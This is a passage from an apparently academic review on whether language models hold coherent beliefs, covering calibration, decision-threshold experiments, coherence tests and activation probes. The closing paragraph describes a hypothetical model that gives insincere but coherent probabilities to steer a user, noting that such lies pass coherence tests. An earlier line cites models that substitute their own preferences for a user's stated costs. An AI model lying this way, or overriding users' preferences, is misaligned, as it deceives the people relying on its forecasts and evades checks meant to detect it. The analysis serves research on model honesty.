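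A belief should also guide action, so a model should choose a positive diagnosis more readily as its stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues found a clear trend of this kind in nine combinations. In six others, the results were compatible with no change across part of the range, and one, Llama on fever, showed the opposite trend.

They prove that such a test can require nothing beyond independence and this rising pattern. If a model satisfies both, its data could have come from a nearly rational agent that sincerely held the stated probabilities. The model might still have misreported its beliefs, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass the test.

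Whether a model acts on its stated probabilities is also separate from whether those probabilities are coherent. In the same experiment, the models violated the law of total probability by much more than a statistical baseline did, and the models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this coherence test.

### One number behind sixteen answers

If any single answer is noisy, a researcher can look for a model's belief across many answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each case, with 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, finding the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

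Three of the questions asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number, one of five phrases or one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One gave no rule or payoffs, and the other 12 stated each of four thresholds, from 5% to 33.3%, in three equivalent ways. For the 33.3% threshold, a prompt could tell the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%, say that a missed case was twice as bad as a needless screening, or offer a bet that won two points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise.

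Smolin and Wilder assume that all 16 answers about a case depend on one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. The stated probability varies randomly around *z*. For each decision,

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of *z*),

where β must be positive, so a higher belief always makes the action more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when the log-odds of *z* equal −α/β. With α = 2.77 and β = 2, for example, this threshold is at *z* = 0.20. The chance of acting is 16% when *z* is 0.10 and 94% when it is 0.50. A larger β makes the switch sharper.

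The researchers assumed that the answers are independent given *z*. This assumption could fail, because *z* has to account for everything the answers have in common. They estimated α and β for each question from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

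For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much worse for weak models. One version of the formula used the stated threshold directly. For the best models, its predictions also stayed accurate for a subject area, or a way of stating the threshold, that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

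Smolin and Wilder looked for several results that would have counted against a single belief. They added a second hidden number, since better predictions would suggest that the answers depended on more than one quantity, and they tried a more flexible curve in place of the simple formula. Neither change helped. Like Yamin and colleagues, they also checked whether decisions carried information about the truth beyond *z*, and found little for capable models. This check is lenient because they inferred *z* from all 16 answers, including the decision being tested.

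They then measured how much of this predictive performance above chance the stated probability could supply alone. For the best models, it was over 90%. For example, if *z* ranked 90% of pairs correctly when inferred from all the other answers, and 87% when inferred from the stated probability alone, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%, because chance is 50%. In weak models, the belief itself predicted less, and the stated probability was a much poorer summary of it.

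A model can score high for ranking and still apply the wrong threshold. If it is told to act above 10% but acts above 40%, its decisions can still be easy to predict from *z*. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the estimated thresholds with the instructed ones for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructions, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. The weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action without one. Risk aversion could explain this, but those models also departed from thresholds stated explicitly in the prompt.

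Every prompt asked the model to reason before answering, which probably made its decisions more consistent with its stated probabilities. A capable model told to screen patients whose risk is above 10% can write down an estimate, compare it with 10% and act accordingly, so the agreement comes partly from having just stated a probability.

The probability a model states also depends on the reasoning that precedes it. For Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, Smolin and Wilder sampled five lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area and asked for a probability five times after each. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a case's probabilities. A probability stated in one session can therefore disagree with an action taken in another because the model's reasoning reached different conclusions.

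### Stated and revealed beliefs

A closer comparison requires a task with known probabilities and stated costs. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models tables of invented past cases, each with up to five yes/no features and an outcome. In one session, the model stated the probability of a positive outcome for a new case. In others, it decided whether to label that case positive under nine pairs of costs, which set thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.

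If a model labels the case positive at every threshold up to 0.6 and negative from 0.7 upward, its decisions imply a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. If its decisions switch back and forth as the threshold rises, no single probability can explain them. The next table gives the share of cases in which the decisions were consistent with a single switch.

| Model | No features | Three features | Five features |
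|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 85% | 90% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Scout, with reasoning | 100% | 88% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 71% | 45% | 45% |

When the decisions implied a single belief, it was close to the stated one for the top three settings in the table and further away for the others. This comparison makes the weaker models look better than they are, because it leaves out the cases in which their decisions were not consistent with any belief.

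Sun and colleagues also measured *regret*, the average extra loss from a model's decisions compared with the best possible ones, as a share of the largest possible loss. They separated the regret caused by wrong stated probabilities from the regret caused by decisions that did not follow from those probabilities. With three features, GPT-5.5 without reasoning had a regret of 0.029, of which 0.022 came from decisions that did not follow from its stated probabilities. With medium reasoning, its regret was 0.005, nearly all from wrong probabilities.

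GPT-5.5 without reasoning might have based its decision on a different belief, or it might have misapplied the costs. To find out, the researchers gave it the probability and asked only for the decision. It chose the right action 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning, and reliably with medium reasoning. Much of the mismatch without reasoning may therefore be a failure to work out the threshold, which is weak evidence about what the model believes.

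The researchers then trained the open model Qwen3-8B and found that its stated probabilities and its decisions could improve separately. In a hail-forecasting task, the model stated a probability of serious hail and decided whether to issue a warning.

| What the training rewarded | Change in regret from wrong probabilities | Change in total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 |
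| Good decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 |
| Accurate probabilities and decisions, in separate sessions | −0.136 | −0.159 |

Training on probabilities made the stated numbers much more accurate but hardly improved decisions in separate sessions. The decisions improved greatly when the model was trained on them instead, but its stated numbers stayed almost as inaccurate as before. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model learned to choose actions directly from the evidence.

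In another version of the training, the model stated a probability and then received a reward for acting on it in the same conversation. Total regret fell by 0.122 when the researchers tested the model in that format, but by only 0.008 when they asked for the decision separately. The model had learned to use a probability already stated in the conversation, and without one its decisions barely changed. Because its probabilities had improved, its decisions now agreed with them less often than before training.

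A model may not adopt the costs it is given. Sun and colleagues cite *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), which found that models tend to fall back on their own preferences instead of those a user specifies. If a model did this consistently, the belief inferred from its choices would differ from its stated probability, even if that probability were sincere.

### A shopper that mispredicts its own choices

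Sun and Zhang (2026) found a much larger mismatch in a study of simulated shopping, *From Model Choice to Model Belief*. They told GPT-4o that it was in a shop to buy nappies and asked it to choose Pampers, Huggies or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while the price of Pampers varied from 25 to 40 cents. They asked 1,000 times at each of the 16 prices.

GPT-4o almost always chose Pampers when they were cheaper than Huggies. Above 30 cents, it generally chose Pampers less often as their price rose, and at 34 cents it chose them about half the time. Sun and Zhang then changed the prompt to ask for the probability that the model would choose each option. The stated probability for Pampers stayed between 0.42 and 0.49 at every price, including 25 cents, where GPT-4o had chosen Pampers nearly every time.

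The token probabilities at the point where a reply named a brand matched the choice shares almost exactly. They have to match on average, because at a temperature of 1 the model draws its choice from those probabilities. Sun and Zhang call them "model belief" but take no position on whether models have beliefs. The match therefore does not show that GPT-4o acts on a belief, only that the stated numbers predict its choices poorly.

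Sun and Zhang suggest that models may be unable to put their choice probabilities into words, much as people struggle to say exactly how strong a preference is. The prompt that asked for probabilities may also have contributed, because it told the model not to "just pick one brand", which could discourage answers near 0 and 100%. Requiring a one-word answer also made the share choosing Pampers change more sharply with price.

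### Model, task or method?

Reasoning helps when a decision requires calculation. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-5.5, which acted on its probabilities with reasoning but often failed to without it. In the medical tests, GPT-5 did only slightly better with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning, a difference well within the uncertainty, but those prompts didn't specify how bad each kind of error would be, so there was no threshold to calculate.

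Even a capable model's reliability varies by task. Adding DeepSeek R1's action reduced prediction error by 22% on heart disease but did not reduce it on infant crying. A good result on invented tables therefore does not guarantee that a model's stated probability explains its decision about a real patient.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the methods. Yamin and colleagues test whether the stated probability leaves anything out, and with enough data their test will detect even a tiny omission. Smolin and Wilder's 90% is the share of the predictable behaviour that the stated probability captures. A strong model could fail the first test and score well on the second, and the small failures of GPT-5 with high reasoning are consistent with this.

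The nappy study differs from the others in all three respects. It used an older model without a reasoning mode, and it compared stated probabilities with choice frequencies instead of decisions at known thresholds. Most importantly, it asked the model to predict its own behaviour. Whether a patient has kidney disease does not depend on the model's decision, but no independent fact determines which nappies a simulated shopper prefers. The stated 0.45 might be a reasonable guess at how real shoppers divide between the brands. Sun and Zhang repeated the choice experiment with GPT-5.2 and found the same pattern in choices and token probabilities, but they do not report its stated probabilities. Asking a current reasoning model for those would help show whether the mismatch is specific to GPT-4o or comes from asking a model about its own choices.

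## What incoherent answers show about a model's beliefs

A model that gives a ferry a 70% chance of running and a 40% chance of not running has broken a rule of probability. A researcher who concludes that the model's beliefs are incoherent is assuming that the two numbers measure those beliefs accurately. The test therefore checks two claims together, that the beliefs are coherent and that the numbers measure them accurately, which creates a *joint-hypothesis problem*. Matta and colleagues point out that a violation shows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one.

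A nurse who reads 37°C and then 39°C from the same patient within a minute will blame the thermometer, because she knows body temperature doesn't change that fast. Nobody has such independent knowledge of a model's beliefs, or even knows whether it has any, so incoherent answers could come from incoherent beliefs or from a faulty way of measuring them. Matta and colleagues define credence as an ideal to compare answers with and do not assume that the model has one. They add that the cause may not matter in practice, since either fault makes the numbers unfit for uses that need coherent probabilities.

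### What agreement can rule out

Matta and colleagues suggest attributing incoherence to the model's beliefs if a readout breaks the rules of probability but doesn't change when the question is reworded. None of their readouts clearly met this condition. They asked Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking about 1,500 facts in two wordings each, and the sampled frequency of its most common answer differed by 0.163 on average between wordings. Its stated probabilities differed by only 0.025, but this was because nearly all of them were close to 1.

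A readout that passed the paraphrase test could still be wrong in the same way every time. Suppose a model has coherent credences of 0.70 and 0.30 in a claim and its negation, but always outputs the square root of its credence. Its answers will be 0.84 and 0.55 however the question is worded. They sum to 1.39, so they are incoherent even though the model's credences are coherent.

Agreement between different readouts has the same weakness, because a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt proposes could raise both the stated probability and the token probability of "Yes". Disagreement is more informative, because if the model has a single credence, two conflicting readouts cannot both be accurate. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token and stated probabilities erred in opposite directions on the same statements and negations, so at least one of them is misleading, whatever the model believes.

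### Do models have credences at all?

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) separates three questions: what researchers mean when they say a model is 75% confident, whether models have degrees of confidence, and whether current methods can measure them.

They argue that researchers who call a model confident mean it literally. "Confident" can't be shorthand for a token probability, because researchers call models confident about who directed a film, not only about which word comes next. It also can't mean only that the model produces useful numbers, because researchers often say they want honest models, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person.

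On the second question, Keeling and Street understand credences as mental states that help to cause behaviour, as they do in people. They set aside what models write about their own confidence, since a model that imitates human text would write such things even if it had no credences. A better argument for credences is that they might best explain what models can do. For example, a model can use text commands to find its way around a simulated space and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But it might also succeed by using statistical patterns in language.

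Probes on a model's activations can predict better than chance whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street reply that this doesn't show that the activations encode beliefs. If a model had desires and tended to desire things that were true, a probe could succeed by detecting the desires. A state could also resemble belief without coming in degrees, as credences do. They conclude that models plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive.

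Some of the missing evidence has since appeared. In the Gemma 3 27B experiments described earlier, changing the activations just after an answer raised or lowered the confidence the model then stated, so something graded inside the model affects its reports. Smolin and Wilder also found that one inferred number could predict many different answers and decisions of capable models. This is strong evidence of belief for anyone who accepts *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the number is a belief.

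On the third question, Keeling and Street argue that current methods may fail to measure credences even if they exist. A stated probability depends partly on chance because the model draws its words at random. A sampled frequency depends on the temperature and on whether the user excludes unlikely tokens. To avoid these distortions, they suggest sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of 1, but they know of no mechanism that would make the resulting frequencies match the model's confidence.

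The objection about chance is weaker for some newer models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, which nearly always repeated its answers in the stock experiment by Andrews and Sarkar. But a repeatable number can still measure the wrong thing, so the lack of a known mechanism remains a problem.

### Defining credence by the chance of "yes"

Token probabilities are about words, and credences are about claims, so a researcher needs a rule that connects them. Keeling and Street consider three.

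1. The credence is the probability of "Yes". This leaves out "Sure" and "Absolutely".
2. The credence is the total probability of all affirmative answers. This comes out too low if the model gives some probability to irrelevant words, such as "triangle".
3. The credence is the total for affirmative answers divided by the total for affirmative and negative answers.

They reject the third rule too, because it ignores answers such as "probably" and "perhaps". Suppose affirmative answers have a total probability of 0.30, negative ones 0.10 and "probably" 0.60. The rule gives 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 and discards the answer the model was most likely to give. There is also no obvious way to combine a 60% chance of writing "probably" with the degree of confidence that "probably" expresses. Since token probabilities change with the wording, any rule also requires choosing one wording of the question over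 others with the same meaning.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a version of the third rule. Their *Minimal Assent Connection* uses the prompt "Is it the case that p?" and defines

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent)).

The definition of assent includes longer replies, such as "I couldn't agree more," but leaves out replies that express a degree of certainty. On this view, "I am quite sure that p" asserts p and adds a comment on the speaker's state of mind. Whether such comments match the model's credence is a separate question, so they should not be part of the definition. This argument works for "I am quite sure that p" but not for "probably p," because someone who says "probably p" has not plainly asserted p.

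Their definition doesn't require the credences in a claim and its negation to sum to 1. They regard that rule as a standard a rational believer should meet, so a model can break it and still have credences. If the definition is right, the joint-hypothesis problem disappears, because the readout is accurate by definition and any violation is incoherence in the model's credences. But the choice of readout then needs a justification. A yes/no token rule of this kind implies that Qwen3.8-27B often rejected both a statement and its negation, while the model's stated probabilities more often imply that it accepted both.

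### When the rules apply

Hofweber and colleagues also ask whether a model ought to be coherent. A toaster is not irrational for lacking coherent beliefs, because the rules of rationality don't apply to it. Their argument has four steps.

1. A belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Imagining is different, since there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a chef when you aren't.
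2. In a model trained only to predict text, internal states are defective only if they make the predictions worse. Even an internal picture of the world is just a means to that end, and a false picture would do its job if it predicted the text better.
3. Such a model therefore has no beliefs, and the rules of coherence don't apply to it. Its training text contradicts itself, so a good prediction may give both a claim and its negation more than 50%.
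4. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a standard for the internal states. They can then be beliefs, and the rules apply because, as Joyce proved, any incoherent set of credences is further from the truth than some coherent set, whatever the facts are.

On this view, the base models that failed ModelLog's negation test were not irrational, because they had learned only to predict text.

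One objection to the fourth step is that human raters reward answers they believe are true, and those answers may be false. Hofweber and colleagues accept that this needs more work, but point out that philosophers have raised similar doubts about whether human perception connects us to the world or only to how it appears. The objection is weaker when the reward depends on a checked proof or the outcome of a forecast.

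A model trained first on contradictory text and then with rewards for truthfulness is subject to two standards that can conflict. If it contradicts itself, it may be reasoning badly or accurately imitating its training text. Hofweber and colleagues propose separating these explanations by training models on artificial text whose inconsistency the researcher controls. In related experiments, they found that a model's probabilities seemed to follow the degree of inconsistency in its training data, so some incoherence may come directly from the text.

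### Are next-word predictors bound to be incoherent?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that the design of language models guarantees incoherent answers. The argument has three premises.

1. A language model chooses its replies according to its token probabilities, by taking the likeliest token or by drawing one at random.
2. An ideally rational model's token probabilities would be *semantically coherent*, meaning that they reflect one consistent view of the claims that the words express. For example, "yes" to "Is A true?" would be as likely as "no" to "Is A not true?"
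3. The model is uncertain which probability to write, and no single view of the probabilities has more than half of the total.

In Goldstein's example, A and B cannot both be true, and the model divides its token probability among three views of how likely they are.

| View | Model's probability for this view | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
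| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. A model that always writes the likeliest answer writes "30%" when asked about A, since that answer has a token probability of 0.4. For B it writes "40%". But for "A or B" the second and third views agree, so "30%" has a probability of 0.6 and the model writes that instead of 70%, the sum of its other two answers. If each bet pays $100, the model will buy the bets on A and B for $70 in total and sell the bet on "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happens.

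A person unsure which view was right could avoid this by averaging them, which gives 21%, 25% and 46%, where the first two add up to the third.

Goldstein applies the same reasoning to choices. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the preference order A, B, C and 0.2 each to B, C, A, to C, A, B and to C, B, A. Its most likely answers are then A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. Someone could repeatedly trade the model around this cycle and charge a small fee for each swap, which economists call a *money pump*. Drawing answers at random is worse, because the model can then contradict itself on a single question.

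The third premise is the weakest. A model can calculate the average before it writes anything and then give "21%" nearly all of the token probability. Goldstein replies that training works against this, because people write many different numbers and the best prediction of their text spreads probability over those numbers. That is true of a model trained only on text. But Goldstein mentions reinforcement learning only in a footnote and treats it as irrelevant to the argument. If training rewards forecasts by their Brier score, a model that holds the views in the table gets the highest expected reward by answering "21%" every time, and it no longer benefits from matching the variety in human text.

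Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest that GPT-OSS-120B seldom had the kind of uncertainty that Goldstein's example needs. If no answer to a question had a probability above one half, five independent replies would all match at most about 6% of the time, but the model's replies all matched for 95% of questions. Its answers were still incoherent on many stock-days, so that incoherence must have come mainly from something else.

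The premise is more plausible when a model's reasoning varies between sessions, since each line of reasoning may lead firmly to a different number. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee coherence either. When Qwen3-8B was trained with rewards for good forecasts, its probabilities for a claim and its negation became less consistent.

The best recent results are strong evidence against a large, unavoidable incoherence in language models. In Potash's tests, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 nearly matched their own decompositions, even across separate calls. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of the axioms of rational choice in models' choices, but far fewer when the models used more reasoning tokens. Goldstein may still be right that no language model will be exactly coherent on every question, but the same is true of people.

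### From incoherence to having no beliefs

Goldstein also doubts that such systems could have beliefs and desires. Many theories of belief allow some irrationality, because we can often explain a person's behaviour as the pursuit of goals based on beliefs, with some noise or a few known biases. Goldstein argues that token probabilities explain a language model's behaviour better than this kind of explanation does. People's beliefs combine with their desires to produce actions, whereas a model's token probabilities produce words without any desire.

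However, explaining a model's answers by token probabilities doesn't rule out explaining them by beliefs, just as explaining people's behavior by neurons doesn't rule out explaining it by beliefs. Saying that a model advised insurance because that token was likely doesn't let us predict what it will advise when the premium doubles, but combining a belief with a stated cost does. For capable models, such predictions are fairly accurate. Goldstein accepts that a network could contain something like credences and goals that control its token probabilities, but argues that its incoherent outputs would still prevent them from counting as beliefs. This argument depends on how incoherent the outputs are.

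Goldstein suggests that a model might have beliefs in the everyday sense if it is coherent as often as people are. GPT-5 easily met this standard on the US election questions, though not in separate sessions.

### Four readings of the same answers

Suppose the model again gives 0.70 to "runs" and 0.40 to "does not run". There are at least four ways to understand this.

- The model has no credence about the ferry. The numbers are just plausible replies to two different prompts.
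- It has one coherent credence, and the readout adds noise.
- It has a different credence in each session, depending on the wording and on the reasoning it happens to write.
- It has one settled set of credences, and that set is incoherent, as a person's may be.

These readings predict different results in four kinds of test.

| Reading | Reword the question | Average many answers | Ask about both claims together | Offer choices |
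|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credence | Answers follow superficial features of the wording | No reason for coherence | Coherent only if the model makes the visible numbers fit | No single number predicts choices at different stakes |
| One credence, noisy readout | Answers scatter around one value | Incoherence disappears | Errors may remain | One number predicts choices in every session |
| Credence depends on context | Answers shift with the context | Incoherence remains between fixed contexts | Mostly coherent | Choices match probabilities from the same session best |
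| One incoherent set | The same violation recurs | Incoherence remains | Remains unless the model notices and revises | Choices show the same violation |

The predictions are not strict, because a readout that distorts every answer in the same way would also leave incoherence after averaging, as the square-root example shows. Smolin and Wilder suggest something similar for weaker models, which may have a degree of belief that they convert into numbers on different scales for different kinds of question. The answers would then give different probabilities but still rank cases in roughly the same order.

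GPT-OSS-120B's answers on stock returns fit the context reading best, because averaging barely helped but asking the questions together almost removed the incoherence. Irrelevant remarks from the user also made the answers less coherent. A sensible forecaster's credence would not depend on such remarks, so this result fits the no-credence reading too. Asking the questions together can't distinguish the two readings, because a model can produce numbers that add up even if none of them is a credence it holds.

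Putting related questions in one request did not make Jev more coherent on negations, which suggests that either its credences are incoherent or the readout consistently distorts them. For GPT-5.1 with web search, averaging across runs removed most of the error on negations. This fits either noise or differences in context, since each run may have found different news.

A model's decisions provide the best evidence against the view that it has no credences, and Smolin and Wilder also used them to compare sessions. They asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 all 16 questions after each sampled line of reasoning. Probability answers and decisions generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning, but they usually still predicted each other better than chance when the reasoning differed. This suggests that a model has general tendencies to believe certain things and forms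 more exact credences during a session.

Goldstein proposes a similar idea, that the believer may be the *context agent*, which exists for one conversation, instead of the underlying model. Two sessions that disagree would then be like two people with the same education who reach different conclusions, and neither has to be incoherent. But a haulier who uses both answers still has to deal with the conflict between them. The idea also excuses disagreement between sessions too easily, because both sessions had the same evidence about the ferry.

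### Comparing models with people

*A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) recounts a talk on medical decisions by language models in which an audience member objected to the word "beliefs". The speaker answered that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent, and that how researchers ask affects the beliefs they find.

This is a good reply to the argument that incoherent answers prove a model has no beliefs, because the same argument would deny beliefs to people. But it doesn't show that models have beliefs. We attribute beliefs to people partly because of how they act, remember and respond to what they see, as well as how well their answers fit together.

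A fair comparison between people and models also needs similar conditions. A person who answers two questions in one sitting can remember the first answer, but a model in a new session cannot. Asking people the second question weeks later, when they have forgotten the first, would be closer to the usual test of a model. Asking people about two events on one page is closer to giving a model both questions in one prompt. The instructions matter too, because a person's quick guess is not comparable to an answer a model gives after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

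### Looking for beliefs in the activations

A researcher who distrusts a model's words can look for beliefs in its activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) introduced a method for this called *contrast-consistent search*. It trains a probe without labels for which statements are true, relying on the rule that a claim and its negation have opposite truth values.

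1. The researcher writes each statement in two versions, such as "Cats are mammals. Yes." and "Cats are mammals. No.", and records the model's activations for both.
2. The researcher rescales the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately, so that each group has the same mean and spread. This removes the difference that comes only from the last word.
3. A simple probe converts the activations for the two versions into numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the loss described earlier, (*a* + *b* − 1)² + min(*a*, *b*)².

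A probe that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has the same loss as one that gives 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) mentions that Burns and colleagues described a way to settle this without labels, using conjunctions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) instead uses labelled examples and reverses any probe that does worse than chance on them.

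A more serious problem is that other properties besides truth can reverse between the two versions. Suppose every prompt mentions what a teacher thinks about the statement. A probe that detects the teacher's opinion could give 0.95 to the version the teacher would accept and 0.05 to the other. Its loss would be 0.0025, the same as that of an equally confident probe that detects the truth, even if the teacher is usually wrong. The loss therefore doesn't favour the model's own belief over an opinion the model attributes to someone else.

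*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also questions how much the negation rule contributes. Its comparison with other ways of training a probe without labels suggests that much of the method's success comes from using paired statements, so the consistency part of the loss may not be very important. If so, the method's success at finding true statements is weak evidence for the hypothesis behind it, that models store knowledge as credences that follow the laws of probability.

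Later work has tried to make these probes more reliable. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that rescaling removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the word at the end, but the next most prominent difference may not be the model's knowledge. It proposes a different normalization before training. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) keeps the original loss and adds measures of how robust the extracted knowledge is. Such checks can expose an unstable probe, but a probe that consistently detects the teacher's opinion could still pass them.

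These probes can't establish whether a model's beliefs are coherent. Training pushes their outputs for a statement and its negation to sum to 1, so a good score on that rule reflects the probe's training more than the model's beliefs. A fairer test would use a rule that the probes weren't trained to follow, such as the one for conjunctions or partitions. Researchers would also have to show that changing the activations the probe reads changes the model's decisions, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

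### When the answers are coherent

Coherent answers don't establish that a model has beliefs about the world. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) discusses the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that coherence is necessary but not sufficient for a system of beliefs. He thought an interpreter must also be able to see the believer as largely right (*charity*) and connect the beliefs to objects that both of them respond to (*triangulation*). A model that always assigned probability 1 to one invented story would satisfy the rules of probability but meet neither requirement.

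Coherent answers can also be uninformative, like those of the football forecaster who gave the same probabilities before every match.

Coherent answers can also be insincere. Suppose a model's credence that the ferry will run is 0.70, but it answers so as to keep the haulier at home. It could give 0.80 for a storm, 0.10 for the ferry running in a storm and 0.60 for the ferry running otherwise. If it also gives 0.20 for "runs" and 0.80 for "does not run", its answers satisfy the law of total probability (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.20), and no bettor could guarantee a profit against them. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their definition of credence fails for a model that lies, because it depends on the model's own answers. A record of which ferries ran could eventually expose the false forecasts, but more coherence tests could not.
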